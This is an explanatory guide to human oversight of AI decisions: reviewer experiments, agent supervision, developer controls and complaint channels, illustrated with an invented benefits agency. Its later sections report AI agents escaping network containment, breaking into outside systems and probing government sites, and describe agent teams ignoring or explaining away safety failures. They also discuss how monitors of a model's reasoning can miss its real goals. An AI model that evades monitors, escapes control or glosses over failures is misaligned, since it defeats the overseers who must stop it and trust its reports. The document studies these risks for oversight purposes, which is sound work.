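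A benefits reviewer mostly checks facts about the past, such as whether the system counted a wage twice, which she can confirm from the payslip. This gives some reason for optimism about her ability to catch mistakes, because the best-known experiments on algorithms and public decisions asked people to predict the future.

### Experiments with risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a computer's estimate of the risk. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how such estimates change people's predictions. They trained a model on the records of defendants who had been released before trial, so they knew who had been rearrested or had failed to appear in court. When only one of two defendants had done either, the model rated that defendant as riskier about 67 per cent of the time, which is typical of the tools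 courts use.

Green and Chen then recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the data of 554 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk in steps of 10 per cent. The control group saw only the profiles, while the treatment group also saw the model's scores. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

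Across 13,850 predictions, people who saw the model's score predicted less accurately than the score alone. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

The score also affected predictions for black and white defendants differently, although the model did not use race. When the score was higher than participants would otherwise have guessed, its influence on their predictions was 25.9 per cent stronger for black defendants. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was black. An organisation would have missed these differences if it had tested only its software for bias.

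The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect real defendants. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), a crowdsourced study, gives a further reason for caution, because people in it spent less than ten seconds on most cases and did not anchor on the algorithm's predictions. Real judges also consider matters other than the chance of rearrest. But the racial pattern also appears in real courts. According to research by Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

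### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks as different as reading scans and detecting fake reviews.

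On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks, with AI that was right 73 per cent of the time:

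| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong. This complicates oversight, because organisations often buy a system expecting it to outperform their staff. Sterz and colleagues note the irony of having a system overseen by the people whose shortcomings it was supposed to overcome.

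There are reasons to have an overseer besides accuracy. These averages also treat every kind of error in a task as equally bad, while a benefits agency may consider wrongly stopping someone's income much worse than making an overpayment it can recover later. Judging by the tasks described, most of the experiments appear to have given people no information that the AI lacked, which put them in a weaker position than a reviewer who can telephone the claimant.

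The invented agency's reviewers improve on the system despite failing their test. If the agency acted on all 5,000 flags without review, it would treat 60 per cent of the flagged claims correctly. With review it treats 74 per cent correctly, by stopping 2,700 irregular claims and releasing 1,000 that are in order. The agency still doesn't know how well its reviewers would do without the flags, but it could find out by giving them a mixed set of files with the flags removed.

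### Whether professionals correct discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). These participants were more like the people who would oversee real systems.

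The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had added numbers under a time limit and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided alone, another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

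The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the grade the AI gave each applicant for being a man or a woman. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human overseers did not prevent the discrimination, even when they had received a warning.

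Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless attribute the results to algorithm aversion, because the participants often ignored the AI. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The experiment shows that a reviewer can often reject an AI's advice and still be influenced by its bias, which is another reason not to rely on override rates.

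In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Few reviewers get such feedback, but the invented agency could provide it by telling reviewers after each test which planted errors they had missed.

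The setting was still artificial, since the job was only five minutes of adding up numbers and the sums of money were small. But the participants do this kind of work for a living, and over half often used decision-support software in their jobs. In its own summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Mistaken scores in Allegheny County

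The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, the system has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. For the highest-risk cases, it also displays a "mandatory screen-in" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the case.

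After the launch, the county discovered and disclosed that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, often returning zeros instead of real data. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score each worker had seen with the score she should have seen, using 11,802 reports in which she had a genuine choice.

Workers screened in 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were somewhat more likely to resist the system when it was wrong, even though they needed approval to do so, but more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation.

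Workers did much better when the score they saw was too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators' findings support these choices. Investigators opened a case after more than half of their visits to families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of visits to other families in the same range.

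The researchers could not run a controlled trial because giving false scores to child-protection hotline workers would be unethical. A score is "wrong" here if it differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Many of the miscalculations were small. Nobody investigated the cases that workers screened out, so the number of children they missed is unknown.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several working conditions helped the workers catch mistakes. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still showed the correct data. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. Workers hired later will not have that experience, so a county that wants to keep the skill may have to make them practise on cases without the score. The invented agency could do the same with its reviewers.

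### Whether older results apply to current systems

Most of the experiments described so far used older AI systems, which typically produced a score or recommended one of a few options. Today's systems can write a page of fluent reasons for a decision, and they are right far more often on many tasks.

The 2024 team has repeated its analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so there is no sign that people have become better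 or worse at combining their judgment with a machine's.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second result is based on much less evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work and warn that errors may remain. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually take a long time to publish, so many of the systems in the analysis are older than the ones organisations now use.

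Catch rates from older studies are probably a poor guide to how well reviewers will catch a current system's mistakes. The link between reviewers' performance and their ability relative to the AI's seems more likely to last, since it appeared with both generations of AI. It is also a reason to expect oversight of single outputs to become harder, because as a system improves, fewer reviewers will be better than it at the task, and each will see fewer errors to learn from. The invented agency should repeat its test whenever the provider changes the model, even if the new version is more accurate.

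### The case against relying on oversight

In 2022, Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Yiling Chen, used such findings to make a broader argument. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, because everyone assumes that they can, the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can buy a system that it would otherwise have to reject, and both agency and vendor can blame the human reviewer when the system goes wrong.

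This could happen at the invented agency. Its reviewers save 1,000 households a year from losing money they would have lost if the agency had acted on every flag. But the director might have rejected a system that is wrong in two out of five flags if nobody had promised her human review. In that case, the other 1,000 households lose their payments partly because human review made the system look acceptable.

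Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system. Walter (2023) similarly concludes in a policy brief on the AI Act that organisations should use human monitors only where they have proved effective in the case at hand. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes, and that it should not serve to deflect accountability. It gives poor implementation and lack of control as frequent causes of such outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

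In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also questioned the value of a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that regulators consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used AI. Under that approach, a bank could not defend a bad lending process by showing that an employee had approved each letter.

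Defenders of oversight can cite Allegheny County, where removing the workers would have let every mistaken score through. Removing reviewers who miss mistakes would not make the tool itself any safer. De-Arteaga and colleagues see their results as a warning against full automation, because any system can develop a similar fault. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators found errors made by automated systems.

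Green asks for evidence that oversight works, and De-Arteaga and colleagues provide some for one hotline, so the two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. In practice, they disagree about what an organisation may do before it has such evidence. Green's position seems stronger when the decision can take away someone's income. The invented agency tested its reviewers three months after it recorded the risk, and at the rate the test found, about 250 households would have wrongly lost payments in the meantime. It could have run the test on old files before the system affected anyone.

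### What improves a reviewer's performance

Training is the most common remedy, but Sterz and colleagues report that it has inconsistent effects, as does showing people how confident the system is. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a very short form of training, failed. Practice with feedback on real types of error looks more promising than a presentation about automation bias, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

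Some experimental evidence supports delaying the AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested designs that made people think before accepting a suggestion, for instance by having them make their own decision before seeing it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. They also liked the designs less, so staff who can choose their own software settings may switch the delay off.

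Evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people using AI improved more over their unaided performance when its advice came with an explanation. They may not have caught more errors, since a convincing explanation could also improve performance by persuading people to follow good advice more often, even if they followed more bad advice too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the algorithm worked but not judge whether its output was correct, but could not tell whether an explanation would have exposed the fault in Allegheny County or discouraged workers from opening the records.

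An explanation is probably most useful when it includes details that show the reviewer where to look. The invented agency's reviewer can check "two wage payments in March, on the 2nd and the 30th" against the payslips, but "Income too high" gives her nothing to check.

Workload is easier for a manager to change, and reducing it may help because time pressure can increase overreliance. Choosing a system whose errors are easier to predict can reduce the number of cases that need review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on audits of medical records. Two agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but to reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the other 29.6 per cent.

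Dividing the work between a person and an AI system may help more than having the person repeat all of it. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI achieved better results when they handled different parts of a task. This association is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. At the invented agency, the system could match wage entries to dates, and the reviewer could contact claimants about entries that remain unclear.

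Under the register, the failed test means the invented agency keeps paying flagged claimants while it investigates. This gives it time to try one change, such as adding payslips to the files, and test again before considering another. Each test will need new planted files because the reviewers may remember the old ones.

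## Supervising AI agents and the development of new models

The invented benefits agency's system produces one flag for each suspicious claim, and a reviewer decides what to do about it. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as email and databases. Suppose the agency adds an agent that, for each flagged claim, looks up wage records, writes to employers, compares their replies with the claim, updates the file and drafts a decision.

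### Why nobody can approve every step

If the agent takes 40 steps per claim, preparing the 5,000 flagged claims takes 200,000 steps a year. A reviewer who spent one minute approving each step would need more than 3,300 hours, compared with 2,500 hours to review all the files without the agent. She would probably also stop reading the requests, since most would look alike.

Errors also build up. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated, it completes all 40 steps correctly in only about 67 per cent of claims, leaving about 1,650 claims a year with at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and an agent can sometimes correct its own. But if it opens the wrong person's wage record at the third step, the decision will be wrong even if the other 39 steps are faultless.

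An AI agent can also cause harm before anyone reviews its work. If it sends a letter on Monday telling an employer about a claimant's benefits, a reviewer who reads the file on Friday cannot take the letter back. Longer tasks increase this risk. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When a few staff used a long-running model, they saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused their access to the model.

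### Limits, samples and monitors

A deployer can save its reviewers' time for the actions that do most damage or are hardest to undo. The invented agency might set these rules:

| Action by the agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read wage records | Allowed, but only for the claim it is working on |
| Ask the claimant for a payslip | Allowed, using a standard letter; a reviewer checks a sample |
| Write to an employer | A reviewer approves the letter first |
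| Stop a payment | A reviewer opens the file and decides |
| Delete a record or extend its own access | Blocked |

The agency should enforce the last rule by withholding the access an agent would need to break it, because the agent might not follow a written instruction. The agency also needs a log of what the agent did, since the agent's own summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

Random samples are good for finding common errors. If 2 per cent of the agent's cases contain a serious mistake, a sample of 100 will include at least one about 87 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent do, the same sample will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. Rare but disastrous actions should therefore be blocked or require approval.

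An agency should test its rule for sending cases to a person before relying on it. Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest rule that meets a reliability target, then test it unchanged on cases they have not used before. Saved cases are enough for this test if the person checks only finished results. If she can step in while the agent is working, she changes what it does next, so the agency has to test the person and the agent together.

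An automated monitor can read everything an agent does and alert a person when something looks wrong. At OpenAI, detectors that need little computing power screen a model's activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough ones, which can page staff. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Monitors can also miss things. Some examine the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research in which this reasoning did not always reflect the model's real goals.

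### A way to stop that works

An alert helps only if someone can act on it quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent being trained on a search task got through a gap in the company's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timings, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

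OpenAI had already said in August that it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert about a critical security boundary. In September, the problem was detected, but the response apparently failed.

In November the company introduced a central stop system, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds after people decide to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even when a researcher has not built a stop function into her program.

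If an agent at the invented agency sent ten letters a minute, it would send about six during a stop that took 35 seconds and 1,500 during one that took two and a half hours. The agency should rehearse a stop on an ordinary working day and time it. It should also check that queued letters are held, that payments continue and that reviewers can tell which cases the agent left half finished.

### How software developers supervise agents

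Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All the developers used agents at work at least weekly, and twelve worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do.

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent began. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it, often dividing the work into pieces small enough to check. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because such small tasks finished quickly.

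Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code themselves, and each time the agent fixed something they had to check everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts:

- Developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They accepted code because it passed its tests, although code can pass every test and still not do its job.
- They skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd.
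- When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent.

One participant released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake. Some were much stricter. A developer whose code had to fit into a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

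Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, but interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The sample was also small and drawn mostly from well-funded technology companies. The participants' habit of not watching would be riskier with an agent that works unattended for hours.

A reviewer at the invented agency would take the first shortcut if she read the agent's note that "the employer confirms one wage payment" without opening the employer's reply. The agency can test for this by planting cases in which the note does not match the reply.

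### When several agents share a task

Each agent in a team may do its own part well while none of them deals with a problem in the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to no more than 1,000 dollars. The two goals could not both be met, because even a perfect choice of patients would have cost about 1,445 dollars per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

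Teams of one managing agent and eight programming agents usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the proportion of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With the two least capable models, the gap was about five points or less. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

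Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. They tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and when they noticed that it was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. This is diffusion of responsibility, which can also affect human overseers. These behaviours accounted for most of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the recommender.

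Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, naming one agent as safety lead and letting it change any part of the software helped more, though the effect varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the managing agent worked most reliably. The specification alone did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

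The safety lead was itself an AI agent, so these results do not show what a person in that role would achieve. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Anthropic's models and used another AI model to classify the agents' behaviour. A deployer with a team of agents could still reasonably make one agent responsible for testing the whole result, and name a person who receives its findings and can act on them.

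### Oversight while a model is being developed

A developer has to supervise a model long before selling it. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

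OpenAI suspended some work immediately. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. These measures did not prevent the AI agents' escape in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company's earlier security upgrades had not been enough. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

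In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's trained behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | The model's trained behaviour, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

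A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Staff use is a large step because the model can then access the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

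There is some evidence that these reviews affect decisions. In September OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). An auditor should give more weight to one decision to withhold a model than to a description of the review procedure.

Several groups have the power to stop or delay work. Safety, security and research staff are expected to pause a run after a serious alert. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is revising, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for release decisions. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments*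 (2025).

A review before release comes too late to prevent harm during training. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases.

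### Who outside the company can check

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company therefore set its own condition for resuming and judged whether it had met it. Outsiders could not easily tell even when the pause began. Condon reported that OpenAI decided on it hours after a disclosure on 25 September, but the company later said it began on 20 September.

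Independent researchers have nevertheless found things that OpenAI had not confirmed. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. Two other research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July break-in.

In November OpenAI began admitting outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company can examine safeguards and monitoring as well as the finished model. But the company grants their access voluntarily and can withdraw it when the findings become uncomfortable.

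A public authority with its own powers would not need the company's consent. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. But US President Donald Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Existing law may also leave gaps during development. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law, and the framework's risk procedures apply to released models but only in some cases to internal ones.

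Other developers publish safety policies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies share features such as conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assess twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria to find out what each one commits its company to do. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

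Anthropic's statement is hard to compare with OpenAI's record, because a company that reports no pause may have better safeguards or may have noticed fewer problems. Measured times are more useful. OpenAI's two and a half hours was a poor result, but publishing it lets outsiders judge whether the new system is better. A good policy would state who can halt training, how long a halt takes and when the company last tested the procedure.

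### Whether people should keep the final say

All these arrangements assume that people should remain in charge. If AI systems become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, that assumption will be harder to defend on accuracy alone. The case for human control depends on the difference between delegating a task and delegating authority.

People who delegate a task to a system choose the goal and the limits, can take the task back and answer for the result. They delegate authority if the system chooses the goals or nobody can reverse its decisions. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute without asking anyone, but a government can still take it off the road. The invented agency would delegate a task if its agent collected payslips, but authority if the agent decided what counts as an irregular claim and no official could overrule it.

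The best argument for delegating more decisions to AI is that it may make them better. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than people. If a system diagnoses an illness more accurately than any doctor, patients could die because a doctor overruled it. This supports delegating the diagnosis, but accuracy is no basis for deciding which treatments a health service should pay for, or whether six weeks without income is a fair penalty for a late form.

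Someone also has to be accountable for choices like these. Voters can remove a minister who sets an unfair penalty, but they have no similar remedy when the penalty is set by a system whose decisions nobody can reverse.

Delegating enough tasks to an agent can also weaken people's authority over it, even if nobody decides to give that authority up. If the invented agency dismissed both its reviewers because the agent made fewer mistakes, its director could still switch the agent off, but nobody at the agency would know how to review the following week's flags, of which there would be about 100.

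## Setting up a complaint channel that affected people can use

When a reviewer misses an error, the person affected may be the only one able to spot it. A complaint channel is any route through which affected people or their representatives can report a problem and have a right to a response. A complaint that asks the organisation to change a particular decision is also an appeal. To complain, people have to learn about the decision, find the channel, be able to use it, describe what went wrong and feel safe enough to go ahead.

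### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

If the invented benefits agency had gone on stopping payments for a year, and its reviewers had performed as they did in the test, they would have stopped 3,700 payments, 1,000 of them wrongly. Suppose 5 per cent of the people whose payments were wrongly stopped had complained, and 1 per cent of those whose payments were rightly stopped.

| Payments stopped by the invented agency | Number | Share who complain | Complaints |
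|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Rightly | 2,700 | 1% | 27 |
| Total | 3,700 | 2% | 77 |

To find the true error rate, the agency has to re-check a random sample of decisions, because an estimate based on complaints can be too low or too high. A director who saw complaints about only 2 per cent of decisions might think the system was working well, although 27 per cent of the decisions were wrong. She might also see that 50 of the 77 complaints (65 per cent) are justified and wrongly conclude that 65 per cent of all stopped payments were wrong. That estimate would be unreliable because people with good reason to complain are more likely to do so.

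Complaint rates can be this low even when no single obstacle is severe. If 55 per cent of people get past each of the five steps before a complaint is sent, only about 5 per cent get past all five. If an agency improved its decision letter so that everyone got past the first step, it would still hear from only about 9 per cent.

Appeal rates in American health insurance are similarly low. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about one in five claims in 2023, and customers appealed fewer than 1 per cent of the denials, according to the health research organisation KFF. In Medicare Advantage, a publicly funded scheme in which private insurers cover mainly older people, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the decisions appealed. People made many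 of these decisions without AI, and the refusals that nobody appealed may have been sounder than those that were appealed.

Low appeal rates can also make a bad system profitable, and an organisation that saves money when its errors go unchallenged has little financial reason to make complaining easier. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients alleged that the insurer UnitedHealth kept using an algorithm to cut off care for elderly people because it knew that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal. They also alleged that more than 90 per cent of those who did appeal won. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

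Some groups complain less than others. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of New York's municipal complaint system, treats complaint counts as a measure of people's capacity to complain. That capacity is strongly related to income, being able to use one's own language, and trust in government. Environmental complaints in China also varied with income and internet access, according to research cited in *Automated Call for Action* (2026). Inspectors could not verify about a quarter of those complaints. Some may have been unfounded, but a smell or discharge can also be gone before an inspector arrives.

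If the invented agency's reviewers miss wrong flags equally often in every group, 400 of the 1,000 people wrongly stopped belong to the minority described earlier. Suppose 10 of them complain, compared with 40 of the other 600. The minority then suffers 40 per cent of the errors but makes only 20 per cent of the justified complaints. An agency that looked for faults only where complaints came from would direct most of its effort towards people outside the minority, who already find it easier to be heard.

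### Telling people that AI was involved

A claimant notices when her money stops and can complain without knowing that software flagged her. A rejected job applicant has much less to base a complaint on. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann describes applicants as "none the wiser" because they receive a rejection, or no answer, without learning why.

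Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system for a listed use makes or helps to make decisions about them. Employers will also have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. These duties, like the others for listed uses, start in December 2027. The GDPR already requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions with significant effects and to give meaningful information about the logic behind them.

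American states are adding their own notice rules. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify employees when they use AI for purposes such as hiring and promotion, but by June the state had postponed the rules on how to do so (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will have to state the tool's purpose and trade name, the personal data it analyses, where the data come from and how to contact the employer. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to make employers give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, so rejected applicants will be able to find out which tool the employer used but not why it led to an unfavourable decision.

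A notice is most useful if it arrives with the decision and contains something the person can check. The invented agency's letter might read:

> We have stopped your payment from 1 April. A computer system marked your claim for checking because it found two wage payments in March, on the 2nd and the 30th. A member of staff then decided that your income was too high. If you are paid every four weeks, this may be a mistake. You can phone us free of charge, write to us or visit any office to tell us what you think is wrong. You do not need to know how the system works.

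A claimant can compare this letter with her payslips in a few minutes. A sentence in the agency's privacy policy saying that it "may use AI" would not satisfy her. The letter leaves out the general rule for raising flags, so it would do little to help a fraudster.

### Making the channel usable

The people most affected by a benefits decision are often the least able to fill in an online form. A woman whose income has stopped may have no phone credit, and she may be reading the decision letter in her third language. The channel therefore needs a free telephone number, a postal address and a counter where staff will write down a spoken complaint and read it back. Interpreters should be available for each of these. The online form has to work with a screen reader and on an old phone, and it should not require an account.

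Deadlines can also exclude people. If an agency allowed two weeks for complaints, a claimant in hospital could miss the deadline before she opened the decision letter. A longer period is safer, with exceptions for people who had good reason to miss it.

A person filling in the complaint form should only have to say what happened, what she thinks is wrong and what she would like the agency to do. It would be unfair to make her prove that the system malfunctioned, because the agency holds the log, the software version and the reasons for the flag, while she has a payslip and what she knows about her own circumstances. A good complaint about an AI system can be as simple as "You have counted my wages twice", with no mention of AI.

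Staff should then work out whether an AI system was involved. At the invented agency, whoever receives the complaint could look up the flag and record the reason for it and the software version. Without that record, ten complaints about the same fault would look like unrelated wage disputes.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's algorithm register, an interviewee explained that the municipality passes a complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's impact assessment noted that nobody tracked error metrics, so staff could settle complaints one at a time without noticing a systematic fault. A member of a civil society organisation could not tell from the register how the city would handle complaints. This person also doubted that complaining would be an efficient way to get redress, and claimants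 who share that doubt may never complain.

### One entry point or several

The contact details for a single entry point are easy to print on every letter, and the complaints are easy to count. But if the entry point is a telephone line that is always busy, people can't use it to complain. Several entry points let people go to a contact they already know, such as the local benefits office or a union representative, but each may send the complainant to another.

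The invented agency could combine the advantages by accepting complaints at any office and recording them all in one register. Staff who receive a complaint would forward it, and the deadline for a reply would run from the day it first arrived. The claimant should never have to resubmit a complaint because she chose the wrong office.

The same rule should apply between deployer and provider. A job applicant cannot know whether the employer chose a bad threshold or the supplier built a bad model. The employer should accept the complaint and ask the supplier for help. Getting that help is easier if their contract sets a time limit for the supplier to answer.

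### Named, confidential and anonymous complaints

An organisation can let people choose how much of their identity to reveal.

| Type of complaint | Who knows the person's name | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | The complaints team and the staff involved in the case | An appeal against one decision | It may deter someone who fears her caseworker |
| Confidential | The complaints team only | A report about how staff behave | The details may give her away |
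| Anonymous | Nobody | A warning about a fault that affects many people | The agency cannot reopen her case |

An appeal must include the person's name so that the agency can find their file. Someone who only wants to report an error, for example that the agency misreads wages paid every four weeks, can stay anonymous because staff can check the claim against their own data. Staff may still have questions, so an anonymous form should give the person a code they can use to return and answer them.

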